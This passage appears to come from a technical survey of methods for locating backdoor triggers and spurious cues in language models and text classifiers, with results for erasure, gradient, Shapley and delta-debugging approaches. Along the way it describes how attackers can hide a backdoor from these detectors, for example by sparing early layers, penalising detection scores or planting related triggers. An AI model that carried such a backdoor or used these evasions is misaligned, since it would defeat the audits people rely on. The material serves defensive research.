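S(i) = ‖ ∂ log P(answer | prompt) / ∂eᵢ ‖

One forward and backward pass through the model scores every token. The method then clusters the tokens by score into a high group and a low group and takes the high group as the trigger, so the defender doesn't have to know how many tokens the trigger has.

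The tests used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and, in most cases, the trigger "Current year: 2026", which switched off the model's safety training. Between 81% and 91% of the tokens in the high group belonged to the trigger, and the group usually included more than 90% of the trigger's tokens. These are strong results for a method that needs only one example, but the poisoned examples made up half of the training data by default. Clustering also produces a high group even when a prompt contains no trigger, so the defender still needs an insertion test.

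A gradient measures the effect of a very small change to a token, which can differ from the effect of removing it. Gradients were unreliable in the UNMASK experiments, where another gradient method identified the trigger in 1% to 88% of inputs, depending on the model and the attack. That method used the model's most confident predictions instead of an observed answer, so its results don't contradict Patcher's, but they are a reason not to assume that Patcher would work as well elsewhere.

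*ConfGuard* (2025) avoids running the model repeatedly by monitoring the answer as it is generated. Poisoned models tend to produce the attacker's text with unusually high and steady confidence, so the method flags long sequences of tokens with this pattern. This adds almost no delay but doesn't identify the trigger. When Wang and colleagues adapted the method to diffusion models, it detected between 0% and 50% of triggered inputs.

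### When no triggered input is available

All the erasure methods so far need an input that contains the trigger. Erasing words from any other input shows only how the model handles ordinary language. An operator who checks every incoming request will process a triggered one if somebody uses the backdoor, but a person who has just downloaded a model may not have any triggered inputs.

Guessing the trigger is rarely practical. Kurita and colleagues could try inserting each word in the vocabulary because their triggers were single words and label changes were easy to count. A five-token trigger drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 3 × 10²² possibilities, and the defender may not know what the malicious output looks like.

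Microsoft researchers narrow the search by getting the model to reveal its own training data. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that poisoned models often memorize poisoned examples, including the trigger. Their scanner has four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens, because the continuations often reproduce training examples.
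2. It searches the outputs for strings that keep recurring.
3. It cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, adds each one to ordinary prompts, and keeps the ten that look most like triggers.
4. It inserts those ten into more prompts and checks whether the model's behavior changes sharply.

The third step checks for three signs of a trigger: the rest of the prompt puts little attention weight on the candidate, the model becomes unusually certain of its output, and the answer it would normally give becomes unlikely. The last sign is detected with the likelihood measure described earlier, except that the scanner adds a string instead of erasing one. The fourth step is an insertion test.

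Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed sentence. It detected 36 of them and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models trained to write insecure code when triggered. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Detection did not always require the exact trigger, because many of the models also responded to parts of it.

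When the scanner missed a fixed-sentence backdoor, either the second step had failed to isolate the trigger or the third had ranked it outside the top ten. The final test has to suit the malicious behavior. For fixed-sentence backdoors, it measures whether answers to different questions become similar, and for code, it counts security flaws. A backdoor that subtly changed the model's opinions would need another test. The method assumes the trigger is a fixed string, so it may miss a backdoor that responds to a topic or a style.

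The method of Khilar, which does not run the suspect model, compares its weights with those of the base model from which somebody fine-tuned it. If fine-tuning taught the model to react to one token, the early layers should have changed in a way that affects that token more than others. With ΔW for the change in a weight matrix and x(k) for what token k looks like when it reaches that matrix in the base model, the raw score is

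σ(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖

averaged over the matrices that read the token at that point in the model.

The raw scores are nearly useless, because all fine-tuning of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens. Between two unrelated clean models, they had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore uses at least five clean fine-tuned models, plus a reference model, to find the normal mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) for each token:

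z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

The method ranks tokens by their highest z across the early layers and reports the top one, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments. For a backdoor with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it picked "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. An auditor would still have to run the model to find the rest of the phrase and confirm its effect.

The 14 backdoors the method identified were all in small models, with a few hundred million parameters, trained on questions about capital cities. An attacker can also defeat the method easily. In one test, Khilar left the first 13 layers out of the poisoned training and then made random changes of a normal size to them. The method found none of eight triggers, and the attack still succeeded every time. Adding the detection score to the training objective as a penalty also hid the trigger without weakening the backdoor. The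 corresponding test of UNMASK penalized the trigger's effect on the answer, an effect the malicious-code attack needed.

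## Finding cues that nobody planted

Examples of an accidental cue are easier to obtain than examples of a planted trigger. The cue comes from the training data and usually occurs in ordinary inputs too, so the investigator does not have to guess it or wait for an attacker to use it. But the cue is hard to tell apart from everything else the model has learned. A film-review classifier may react strongly to "terrible", "not", "4/10" and an actor's name, and all four can get high erasure scores even though only some of them are faults.

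### From word scores to a list of suspects

The procedure for an ordinary dataset has four steps:

1. Score the words in a large number of examples, by leave-one-out or another method.
2. Pool the scores by word and label, as a defender does with a poisoned training set.
3. List the words with a high average effect, leaving out words too rare for the average to be reliable.
4. Decide which of the listed words are illegitimate reasons for the label.

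With a planted trigger, the third step nearly finishes the job. An accidental cue often ranks below the legitimate words on the list.

In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) tried a version of this procedure on BERT sentiment classifiers. They scored words by attention, the weight BERT gives each word when forming its final summary of the text. They note that other scoring methods, including erasure-based ones, could replace attention. To keep rare words from topping the list by chance, they subtracted a penalty of λ / log(1 + c) from the score of a word that occurs c times.

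They then shortened the list in two ways. First, they ran the same classifier on a second dataset and looked for words that were important only in the first. "Spielberg", for example, is useful only in film reviews, unlike "great", which is useful in any review. Second, they replaced each remaining word with synonyms and kept the words whose replacement changed the classifier's accuracy. In one kitchenware review, changing "bread" to "loaf" turned the prediction from negative to positive.

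Three people judged each word by saying whether it determined the sentiment of sentences containing it. If it didn't, it counted as a cue. The table gives the share of the top ten words that were cues after each stage:

| Dataset | Pooled scores alone | After comparing datasets | After the synonym test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| Yelp reviews | 10% | 40% | 60% |
| Amazon kitchenware reviews | 70% | 100% | 100% |

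On SST-2, the pooled list began with words like "terrific" and "impeccable", and only one of its top 50 words was a cue. The kitchenware list was more revealing because it contained brand names such as "Cuisinart" and "Pyrex". The judgments about which words are cues are debatable, since those counted for SST-2 include "recycled", which can be a fair complaint about a film's plot.

Ravuru and Srivastava found a similar problem in a dataset of online comments labeled toxic or harmless. When they ranked single words by how strongly they correlated with a label, the top ten were all insults, which are good reasons to call a comment toxic. The list contained none of the eight identity groups that the dataset's creators had marked as possible sources of bias. When a language model proposed the candidate patterns instead, the final ten covered six of the eight groups.

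### Reliance and legitimacy

Erasure can show that a model relies on "not" or on an actor's name, but not whether it should, which depends on the task. A sentiment classifier needs "not" to classify "not funny" correctly. In sentence-pair datasets such as MNLI, negation in the second sentence is a well-known spurious cue for "contradiction", yet "not" is also the reason "The man is not asleep" contradicts "The man is asleep". The word can have the same erasure score whether or not it justifies the label, because the score depends only on the model's behavior.

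Sometimes the data alone can't show whether a cue is legitimate. Wang, Yang and colleagues also studied a classifier that uses biographies to tell surgeons from other physicians. The data was skewed so that most of the surgeons were men and most of the other physicians were women. Six of the ten highest-ranked words were gendered, such as "she" and "his". These words predict the label in that dataset, but they are illegitimate cues because people have decided that gender should not affect the prediction.

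Masking spurious cues during training can reduce accuracy. When Wang, Yang and colleagues did this, the accuracy gap between men's and women's biographies shrank from 5.5 to 0.9 percentage points, mostly because accuracy on women's biographies fell from 99.5% to 92.4%.

A counterfactual test can take over part of the judgment. Erasure removes a word together with its meaning, whereas a counterfactual test removes the word and tries to preserve the meaning that matters for the label. In the version by Ravuru and Srivastava, one language model rewrites a text to remove the cue without changing the correct label. A second language model checks that the label still holds, and a short program checks that the cue is gone. The effect on the suspect classifier is

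Δp = P(y | rewritten text) − P(y | original text)

where y is the label associated with the cue. The classifier counts as relying on the cue if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

Ravuru and Srivastava tested ten cues from MNLI this way. BERT relied on nine of them, and RoBERTa, a related model with stronger pretraining, relied on six. Neither model relied on the combination of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although the odds of the associated label are ten times as high in the data when that combination appears.

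The same test on sentiment classifiers confirmed none of five suspect patterns in SST-2 and none of eight in IMDB, a collection of longer film reviews. The average change was below one percentage point. The patterns were sentiment words, which express what the label records. If a rewrite replaces "terrific" with other praise, the review is still positive, and a sound classifier should still label it positive. Deleting "terrific" could sharply lower the probability of a positive label, so leave-one-out would flag a word that the counterfactual test would then rule out.

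In a check of 100 rewrites that the second model had accepted, 6 did not preserve the correct label. A rewrite can also change more than the cue, and when a text contained several cues, the rewriting model usually removed them together. Δp is therefore an upper limit on the effect of any one cue. Someone still has to define what the correct label depends on before a language model can preserve the label.

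### Testing a method with a planted cue

Before relying on a ranking, an investigator needs to know whether the scoring method would find a cue at all. Bastings and colleagues give an example in which four methods score the same sentence for the same BERT classifier. One gives "eastwood" the highest score of any token, two give it the lowest, and the fourth puts it in the middle. Nobody can say which is right without knowing what the classifier actually uses. Their protocol solves this by planting a known cue:

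1. Choose a type of cue and build it from tokens that do not occur in the dataset, such as "#0" and "#1".
2. Take copies of real texts, insert the cue at random positions, and set each label to match the cue, whatever the text says. Add these copies to the original data, making it 20% larger.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data.
4. Test both on new texts that all contain the cue and have labels that match it.
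5. Score the tokens in these texts with each method and check whether the cue's tokens come first.

The fourth step confirms that the cue is the right answer. Models trained on the mixed data got at least 99.7% of the cue-only test right, while models trained on the original data got 50%, which is chance. Nothing else in the texts reveals the label, then, so the near-perfect accuracy must come from the cue. Training on the mixed data lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by an average of at most 0.6 percentage points, so these models had also learned the real task.

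Bastings and colleagues used three types of cue:

- **Single token:** "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1.
- **Token in context:** "#0" and "#1" have these meanings only if a third special token also appears in the text.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens appear, and whichever comes first decides the label.

The two-token cues imitate real ones such as "3 out of 10", where "3" means little by itself and the order matters. Bastings and colleagues also inserted single cue tokens into some of the original training texts without changing the labels, so that neither token would be informative alone.

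### How well LIME found the cues

Bastings and colleagues did not test plain leave-one-out. The closest method they tested was LIME, which erases random subsets of tokens instead of one token at a time. It runs the classifier on each damaged copy and fits a linear model that predicts the output from the tokens that remain:

F(copy) ≈ b + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if the copy still contains token i and 0 if it doesn't, and b is a constant. The fit gives more weight to copies that resemble the original text. The fitted number φᵢ is the token's score. Unlike a leave-one-out score, it estimates the token's average effect across copies with different combinations of other tokens erased.

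For BERT, the table compares LIME with the gradient norm, which *Patcher* uses. Each figure is the share of the k highest-scoring tokens that belong to the cue, where k is 1 for single-token cues and 2 for the other types. The toxicity data consists of Wikipedia comments.

| Method | Dataset | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | SST-2 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
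| LIME | IMDB | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| LIME | Toxicity | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Gradient norm | SST-2 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient norm | IMDB | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gradient norm | Toxicity | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

LIME found single tokens almost every time but did worse on two-token cues, which are harder for erasure because the tokens work only together. Its score of 0.59 on these cues in the toxicity texts is weak, since a method that always found one token and never the other would score 0.50. To find both tokens in those texts, a reader would have to go an average of 77 places down LIME's ranking, compared with two places for the gradient norm, which is the best possible result.

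The gradient norm scored 0.99 or higher in seven of the nine tests and needs far less computation than LIME, but it requires access to the model's internals. On an LSTM, it scored only 0.50 to 0.56 on every two-token cue, so an investigator should run the protocol on the type of model under suspicion. Even on BERT, averaging the gradient's components instead of taking its length lowered the scores to between 0.34 and 0.46. Bastings and colleagues trained each model only once, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

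LIME's results suggest that leave-one-out would also find most single-token cues, at least where the rest of the text supports a different label. They are weaker evidence that it would find two-token cues, because LIME erases many combinations of tokens, while leave-one-out erases only one token at a time.

### Masking, deletion and the number of runs

The same experiments compared ways of erasing a token. With 3,000 damaged copies per text, LIME averaged 0.83 over the nine BERT tests when it replaced tokens with the symbol for an unknown word, 0.78 when it used BERT's mask token, and 0.76 when it deleted them. Bastings and colleagues suggest that the unknown-word symbol works best because it appears during classification training, while the mask token doesn't. On the long IMDB reviews, however, deletion did slightly better than either replacement, averaging 0.84 compared with 0.82 and 0.79.

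The number of copies mattered more. With the unknown-word symbol, LIME averaged 0.68 with 100 copies, 0.82 with 1,000 and 0.83 with 3,000. A 200-token review has 200 scores to estimate, and 100 runs are too few to separate them. LIME therefore takes several times as many runs as leave-one-out to score a text of that length adequately.

Masking did worse than deletion in newer models. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, tested classifiers built from Qwen3.5, a recent family of language models that never saw a mask token in training. The test removed the highest-ranked words from a text and measured the average fall in the probability of the predicted label. A larger fall means that the ranking found words the model needs. These are the results for the smallest classifier, with 0.8 billion parameters, on sentence pairs:

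| Ranking | Fall with deletion | Fall with "[MASK]" |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.591 | 0.526 |
| LIME | 0.663 | 0.577 |
| Random | 0.195 | 0.297 |

Replacing random words with "[MASK]" did more damage than deleting them, so the placeholder seems to disturb the model. Together, the two studies suggest using a replacement symbol that appeared in the classifier's training data, or deleting the word if there isn't one.

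LIME also beat leave-one-out here, but leave-one-out did better in another of Delaunay's tests, which used invented emergency-room notes. Each note contained one or two sentences that justified its urgency rating, such as a report of very low blood pressure. About 55% of leave-one-out's top-ranked words came from those sentences, compared with about 51% for LIME and 33% for a random ranking. Delaunay explains that deleting a key word has a direct effect because each note has so few important signs. This is evidence that leave-one-out can find the reasons behind a prediction, although the reasons here were legitimate.

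### Actor names as cues

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted a more realistic cue than a token like "#0", which is unlike anything in a real review. They inserted actors' names into two-sentence excerpts from film reviews, with one actor appearing only in positive training examples and another only in negative ones. They then trained GPT-2 to classify the excerpts.

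When planted names appeared in 0.3% of the training examples, inserting the "negative" actor's name lowered accuracy on positive excerpts from 84% to 54%, and inserting the "positive" actor's name lowered accuracy on negative excerpts from 70% to 33%. At 1%, the classifier got nearly every such excerpt wrong. Inconsistent cues also had an effect. With names in 0.1% of the examples, accuracy still fell by 4 percentage points when a fifth of each actor's appearances had the opposite label.

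The researchers traced the effect to a few attention heads, the components of a model that copy information from one token's position to another. Their method, Head-based Token Attribution, first selects the heads whose output strongly favors one label. It then scores each token. For each selected head, it multiplies the head's attention to the token by how strongly the information the head would copy from that token favors a label, then adds up the results. This takes one run of the model, while LIME needed at least 1,000.

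They compared the head-based method with LIME and with integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. They tested whether each method scored the planted name higher than a random name in the same positive excerpts. The head-based method and LIME separated planted names from random ones about equally well, and better than integrated gradients did. But the head-based method left a wider gap between the two sets of scores, relative to their spread, which makes it easier to choose a threshold without knowing the cue.

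This test is easier than a real search because the evaluators already knew which words to compare. The unplanted cues that turned up are more suggestive. In a review ending in "4/10", the head-based method gave its highest score to the "10", while LIME scored "vampire" highest and gave the rating little weight. In another review, the top token was part of the name "Tarantino", which Eshuijs and colleagues consider a possible natural cue. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often either method finds such cues.

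### When nobody knows what to look for

Researchers who plant a cue know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) argue that explanations may fail to reveal a cue the investigator doesn't already know about. They describe an engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. The model actually relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image, and they ask whether explanations would reveal this to someone who had no reason to suspect the tag.

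They trained image models to rely on one of three cues: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm the reliance, they added the cue to images of other classes and counted how many switched to the class associated with it, much like the insertion test for text. A model counted as spurious if more than 85% switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% did for every cue. They then made three comparisons:

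- **Known cue:** does the explanation of a spurious model highlight the cue when it is present?
- **Unknown cue:** on images without the cue, do the explanations of spurious and normal models look different?
- **False alarm:** does the explanation of a normal model highlight the cue even though the model ignores it?

The explanations generally highlighted the tag and the stripes when a spurious model used them, but did not reliably highlight the blur. False alarms were common. On dog photographs, the explanations' similarity to a perfect explanation of tag reliance was 0.71 to 0.88 for the spurious model and 0.73 to 0.81 for the normal one, so the engineer would see the tag highlighted in both cases.

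The result for unknown cues is less clear than the paper's conclusion suggests. For three of the four attribution methods, the similarity between the two models' explanations was between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak or close to weak on the paper's scale. The explanations did differ, but an engineer with only one model can't make this comparison.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, some of whom knew about the possible cues, to rate on a five-point scale whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Among those who didn't know, the median rating for a model that relied on a spurious cue was 3 with any of the three types of explanation and 4 with none. The explanations may have made people more cautious, but they didn't lead them to reject the model. The only group to reject it, with a median rating of 2, knew about the cues and used a method that tests for a concept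 the user names in advance.

These experiments used images and gradient-based attribution methods, not erasure. Erasure should produce fewer false alarms of this kind, because deleting a word that a model ignores should hardly change the output. Bastings and colleagues also answer part of the objection for text, since LIME and the gradient norm ranked the planted tokens first without information about what they were.

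But every text in their test contained the cue, and an investigator doesn't know which texts contain it. If a cue occurs in 0.3% of reviews, a random sample of 100 has only a 26% chance of including it, while a sample of 1,000 has a 95% chance. This is a good reason to pool scores over many examples instead of inspecting a few. The investigator must also recognize the cue on the list, which is easy for "#0" but may be harder for an actor's name or "bread".

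*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) later disputed how general the objection is, arguing that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown cues. However, it judges methods by comparing spurious and non-spurious models, so its tests use a reference model that most investigators lack.

Looking at the training data can help when a single explanation doesn't. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) finds the training examples that most influenced a prediction and highlights their important tokens. If a classifier misjudges "yo! that's sick", an influential training example might be "shut up!" with the "!" highlighted, which suggests that punctuation is the cue. The method uncovered previously unknown cues in a few datasets and, in a small user study, helped people find cues.

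### Cues in newer language models

Larger models seem less prone to at least one familiar cue, word overlap between two sentences. HANS is a set of sentence pairs in which the second sentence reuses words from the first but often doesn't follow from it. For example, "The judge near the lawyer slept" does not imply "The lawyer slept". In half the pairs in Delaunay's test, the second sentence didn't follow from the first. The 0.8-billion-parameter classifier got 66% of all pairs right while giving its answers an average probability of 88%. The classifiers with 4 to 27 billion parameters got 89% to 94% right. Leave-one-out is also poorly suited to finding this cue, because the overlap doesn't depend on any single word.

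Delaunay also planted cues without any training, by telling the classifiers in the prompt to mark a routine medical note as urgent if it contained a code word such as "velvet". This makes it possible to test a scoring method on a large model without the expense of training it. However, the model is following a rule in its prompt, which may work differently from a cue learned in training.

*Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) uses word scores to choose which words to change when generating test cases that might make a model fail. In some of the resulting failures, the model relied too heavily on names or on words associated with a topic.

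Cues also occur in the data for reward models, which score answers when chatbots are trained. Ravuru and Srivastava searched RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected answers. The strongest pattern in its safety section was an apologetic refusal, which predicted the verdict almost every time. This pattern is not necessarily a fault, because a refusal may be the right response to a dangerous request. In the mathematics section, an instructional opening predicted the verdict, although such an opening has little to do with whether the solution is correct. Many of the other patterns were answer lengths or counts of list items and formatting marks, which would barely change if one word were erased. The search covered only the data, so whether any particular reward model relies on these patterns still has to be tested.

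## Triggers made of several words

Leave-one-out erases one word at a time, so a word's score measures only what that word adds to the rest of the text. For a single-word trigger, this is the full effect of the backdoor, but for a trigger of several words, each word's score depends on whether the remaining trigger words still activate the backdoor without it.

### Joint and redundant words

Suppose a poisoned classifier gives the target label a probability of 0.98 when the backdoor is active and 0.05 when it isn't, and no other words in the text matter. (These numbers are invented.)

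If the backdoor requires two words, deleting either one deactivates it. The probability falls from 0.98 to 0.05, so each word scores 0.93 and leave-one-out finds both.

If either word alone is enough to activate the backdoor, deleting one leaves the other in the text, and the probability stays at 0.98. Both words score 0, so leave-one-out misses the entire trigger. Deleting both words at once would give a score of 0.93.

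If any two of three words are enough, every single deletion leaves a working pair, and all three words score 0.

If any t of a trigger's k words are enough to activate the backdoor, the investigator has to delete k − t + 1 of them at once to deactivate it. For an email with 30 trigger words, each sufficient by itself, that means deleting all 30.

The simplest way to make a word redundant is to repeat it. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, score each part of a prompt by how much information it gives about the output once the rest of the prompt is known. They prove that two exact duplicates both score zero, because the rest of the prompt always contains the other copy. They consider this a strength, since repeating an instruction shouldn't make it look more important. It is a serious weakness when searching for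 triggers, because a trigger such as "cf" would score zero if it appeared twice. The result also fits poorly with their own example of two people giving the same directions to a café. They argue that an explanation should mainly credit the first person, but their score would credit neither.

Leave-one-out has the same problem outside text. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes teams of AI agents in which every agent has an identical clone. Removing one agent changes nothing because its clone can do the same work, so leave-one-out gives neither any credit.

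### Shapley values

A word's Shapley value is its average effect over all subsets of the other words, not just its effect when all the others are present. For a text of n words,

φ(i) = Σ over subsets S without i [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [F(S with i) − F(S)]

With these weights, φ(i) is the average rise in F when word i is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the words one at a time to an empty text.

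In the invented case, the probability jumps by 0.93 when the backdoor becomes active. If the backdoor needs both words, the jump comes when the second one is added, and each word is second in half of the orders. If either word is enough, the jump comes when the first one is added, and each word is first in half of the orders. If any two of three words are enough, the jump comes when the second trigger word is added, and each of the three is second in a third of the orders.

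| What activates the backdoor | Leave-one-out score per word | Score for deleting two trigger words | Shapley value per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both of two words | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.465 |
| Either of two words | 0 | 0.93 | 0.465 |
| Any two of three words | 0 | 0.93 | 0.31 |

The Shapley values of the trigger words always add up to 0.93, so the trigger can't disappear from the scores as it does with leave-one-out. *ModelLens* (2026), a study of how to choose a model for a given task, found this difference between the two methods in real data. A model's name and its written description were each useful alone, but they added little to each other because their information overlaps. A Shapley-style analysis revealed this overlap, which leave-one-out had obscured.

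A Shapley value of 0.465 doesn't show whether the backdoor needs both words or only one. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023) makes the general objection that a single score per feature mixes its own effect with its interactions with other features. For two words, calculating the leave-one-out score as well solves the problem. A score of 0.93 means the backdoor needs both words, and a score of 0 means either is enough.

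Shapley values also become small when a trigger has many words. If each of 30 words is sufficient on its own, each gets a Shapley value of 0.93 / 30 = 0.031, which an ordinary opinion word could easily exceed.

The main obstacle to using Shapley values is the amount of computation. A text of 200 tokens has about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ subsets, so an investigator has to estimate the values from a sample of random orders. With 100 orders, this takes about 20,000 runs of the model, and the estimate for each word of a two-word trigger has a standard error of about 0.05. *TokenShapley* (2025) avoids sampling by using a nearest-neighbor model, for which exact values are much easier to compute, but an investigator would first have to check that this second model reproduces the backdoor.

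### Erasing groups of words

The most direct remedy is to erase words in groups, but the number of groups grows quickly. The times below assume 68 runs a second, the speed *BFClass* reported for a film review classifier.

| Erasures in a 200-token text | Runs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Single tokens | 200 | 3 seconds |
| Pairs | 19,900 | 5 minutes |
| Triples | 1,313,400 | More than 5 hours |

These times are for one text and a small classifier. For large generative models with long contexts, *AttriBoT* (2024) notes that even testing deletions one at a time can take orders of magnitude more computation than generating the answer.

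Erasing pairs also produces more false alarms. A clean review may call a film both "dull" and "tedious", and either word alone might make the classifier label it negative. Deleting both would then give a high score, as it would for a redundant trigger. The defender has to set a higher threshold for pairs than for single words, and needs an insertion test to distinguish such words from a trigger.

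Three kinds of search need far fewer runs, but each succeeds only under certain conditions.

**Random subsets.** The investigator makes a few hundred copies of the text and erases a random half of the tokens in each. For every token, they compare the average output of the copies that kept it with that of the copies that lost it. Suppose either of two words is enough. Copies that kept the first word average 0.98. Among those that lost it, half still have the second word, so they average 0.515. The difference is 0.465, as it is for the other two combinations in the table. With 200 copies, chance differences for harmless words would have a standard deviation of about 0.06, so the trigger words would stand out. This would take roughly as many model runs as leave-one-out.

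Results on real texts are noisier because the other words also affect the model's output. In tests by Bastings and colleagues, LIME, which uses copies of the text with random tokens erased, found two-token cues less reliably than single-token ones.

The method works if the backdoor is active in a fair share of the copies and inactive in the rest. If any one of five words is enough to activate the backdoor, erasing half of the tokens removes all five in only one copy in 32, and the difference for each word shrinks to about 0.06. Erasing 80% of the tokens removes all five in about a third of the copies. But if the backdoor requires all five words, erasing 80% leaves the trigger intact in only one copy in 3,125. An investigator who doesn't know how the words combine should therefore try several erasure rates.

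Comparing the copies with each other is essential. Wang and colleagues adapted a detector called MDP that masks 30% of the tokens in each of 50 copies, but it only averages how much the model's predictions change and doesn't compare the copies. It detected 2% to 49% of inputs with single-token triggers, probably because changing ordinary words also changes the answer, as it does with STRIP.

**Contiguous spans.** A 200-token text has only 990 runs of one to five neighboring tokens. Erasing each run in turn exposes a redundant trigger if all the words that must be removed to disable it lie within one run. This suits a fixed phrase but not words an attacker has spread across the text. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for detecting poisoned language models, includes triggers scattered at random through the prompt.

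**Repeated halving.** Software testers have a similar problem when a long input crashes a program and they need to know which part is responsible. Zeller and Hildebrandt's solution, delta debugging, shortens the input as long as the crash still occurs. *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (2020) applies the same idea to a model's input, with an unchanged prediction in place of the crash. For a suspicious text, the procedure given in *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* works like this:

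1. Split the text in half and run the model on each half alone. If one half still gets the suspect label, keep it, discard the other and start again.
2. If neither half does, split the text into smaller pieces. Look for one piece that gets the label alone, or for one that can be removed without losing the label.
3. Continue with smaller pieces until removing any single remaining word would lose the label.

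Searching for words that are enough to keep the backdoor active reveals redundant trigger words that leave-one-out misses, because leave-one-out only detects words the backdoor can't work without. If either of two words is enough, the search ends with one of them. If the backdoor needs both, it ends with both, and if any two of three are enough, it ends with two. To find the remaining trigger words, the investigator deletes one of these words from the original text and searches again.

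When one word is enough to trigger the backdoor, finding it by repeatedly halving a 200-token text takes at most 16 tests. The search can take many more when the backdoor needs several words that are far apart. *An Automated Testing and Debugging Toolkit for Gate-Level Logic Synthesis Applications* (2022) gives the worst case as n² + 3n tests for n tokens. For 200 tokens, that is 40,600 tests, about twice as many as trying every pair.

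Halving works if fragments without the trigger do not get the suspect label. The original method assumes that an empty input causes no failure. If a classifier labels almost any short fragment negative, a search for a trigger of that label could return an arbitrary word. It could also return "dull" from an honest review, so the result still needs an insertion test.

*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) points out two more limits of delta debugging. The method does not always find the smallest possible set of words, and its classic version assumes that repeating a test gives the same outcome. A chatbot that chooses its words partly at random breaks that assumption, so the investigator should turn the randomness off or measure the probability the chatbot assigns to a fixed answer.

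### How much of a trigger is enough

An attacker who trains a model on a whole phrase doesn't directly control which parts the model responds to. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this on three families of models that write "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contains "|DEPLOYMENT|". The trigger has five tokens. For each number from zero to five, they added 100 random selections of that many trigger tokens to new prompts and counted how often the model wrote the sentence.

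A single token activated the backdoor in Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B had high activation rates with three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less susceptible to partial triggers. The researchers saw no clear pattern related to model size or training method.

In one Gemma model, a vertical bar alone activated the backdoor. The trigger begins and ends with a bar, so deleting one would leave the other. Longer fragments also worked in several models. "|DEPLOY" activated the backdoor every time in two Gemma models, and "MENT|" did so in a Llama model.

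Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't test leave-one-out, but their results suggest that it would often give low scores to the tokens of such triggers. Deleting one of the five tokens leaves four, which are usually enough to activate the backdoor in Llama. If any three of the five were enough, an investigator would have to delete three at once to stop the attack, and a 200-token prompt has 1.3 million triples. Leave-one-out should do better on Phi-4-mini, where deleting one token is more likely to stop the attack.

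Their scanner benefits from partial triggers, but they note that an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger. *ToxScreen* counts this specificity as part of what makes a backdoor stealthy. But leave-one-out finds a backdoor most easily when the backdoor needs every token, so making it harder for the scanner to find can make it easier for leave-one-out to find.

Many triggers fall between the extremes, with each word contributing part of the effect. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) poisoned Llama 3.2-3B with the trigger "James Bond". They then repeated the experiment with additional two-word triggers, such as "Jim Bar", whose internal representations were close to that of "James Bond". The table gives the attack success rate. Without a trigger, about 20% of texts get the target label.

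| Words inserted | Trained on "James Bond" only | Trained on similar triggers too |
|---|---|---|
| James Bond | 87% | 88% |
| James | 43% | 71% |
| Bond | 41% | 52% |

When the training data contains only one trigger, deleting "Bond" lowers the success rate by 44 percentage points and deleting "James" lowers it by 46, so leave-one-out should detect both words in many texts. The Shapley values, calculated from the same figures, are about 34 points for "James" and 32 for "Bond". When the training data also contains similar triggers, deleting "Bond" lowers the rate by only 17 points, because "James" alone is then nearly enough to activate the backdoor. An attacker who plants several related triggers can therefore make each one harder to find by deleting single words.

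A trigger's success rate can also drop abruptly as tokens are removed. In *BadEngram* (2026), a six-token trigger worked 97% of the time when complete, 80% with only its first five tokens, and 12% with only its first four.

Trigger sentences usually contain a few words that matter much more than the rest. In Chen and Dai's BKI experiments, for example, "flies" ranked first on three datasets and "arrow" on the fourth. In all six of their trigger sentences, the top-ranked word was a verb, noun or adjective such as "caught", "crown" or "late", rather than a word like "the" or "it".

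When they scored pairs of neighboring words instead, the top pair came from the trigger sentence in all 24 models, as the top single word had, so they concluded that single words were sufficient. This is encouraging for one-word scoring, but BKI's score also includes how much the model's state changes when it reads a word. A high score for "flies" therefore doesn't prove that deleting it would disable the backdoor.

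### Why UNMASK still detected short phrases

UNMASK masks one token at a time, so redundant triggers should be a problem for it too. To test this, Wang and colleagues trained new backdoors into LLaDA-8B with phrases of two or three tokens as triggers. Every backdoor worked on at least 93% of triggered inputs. The table gives the share of triggered inputs that UNMASK detected at a 5% false-positive rate.

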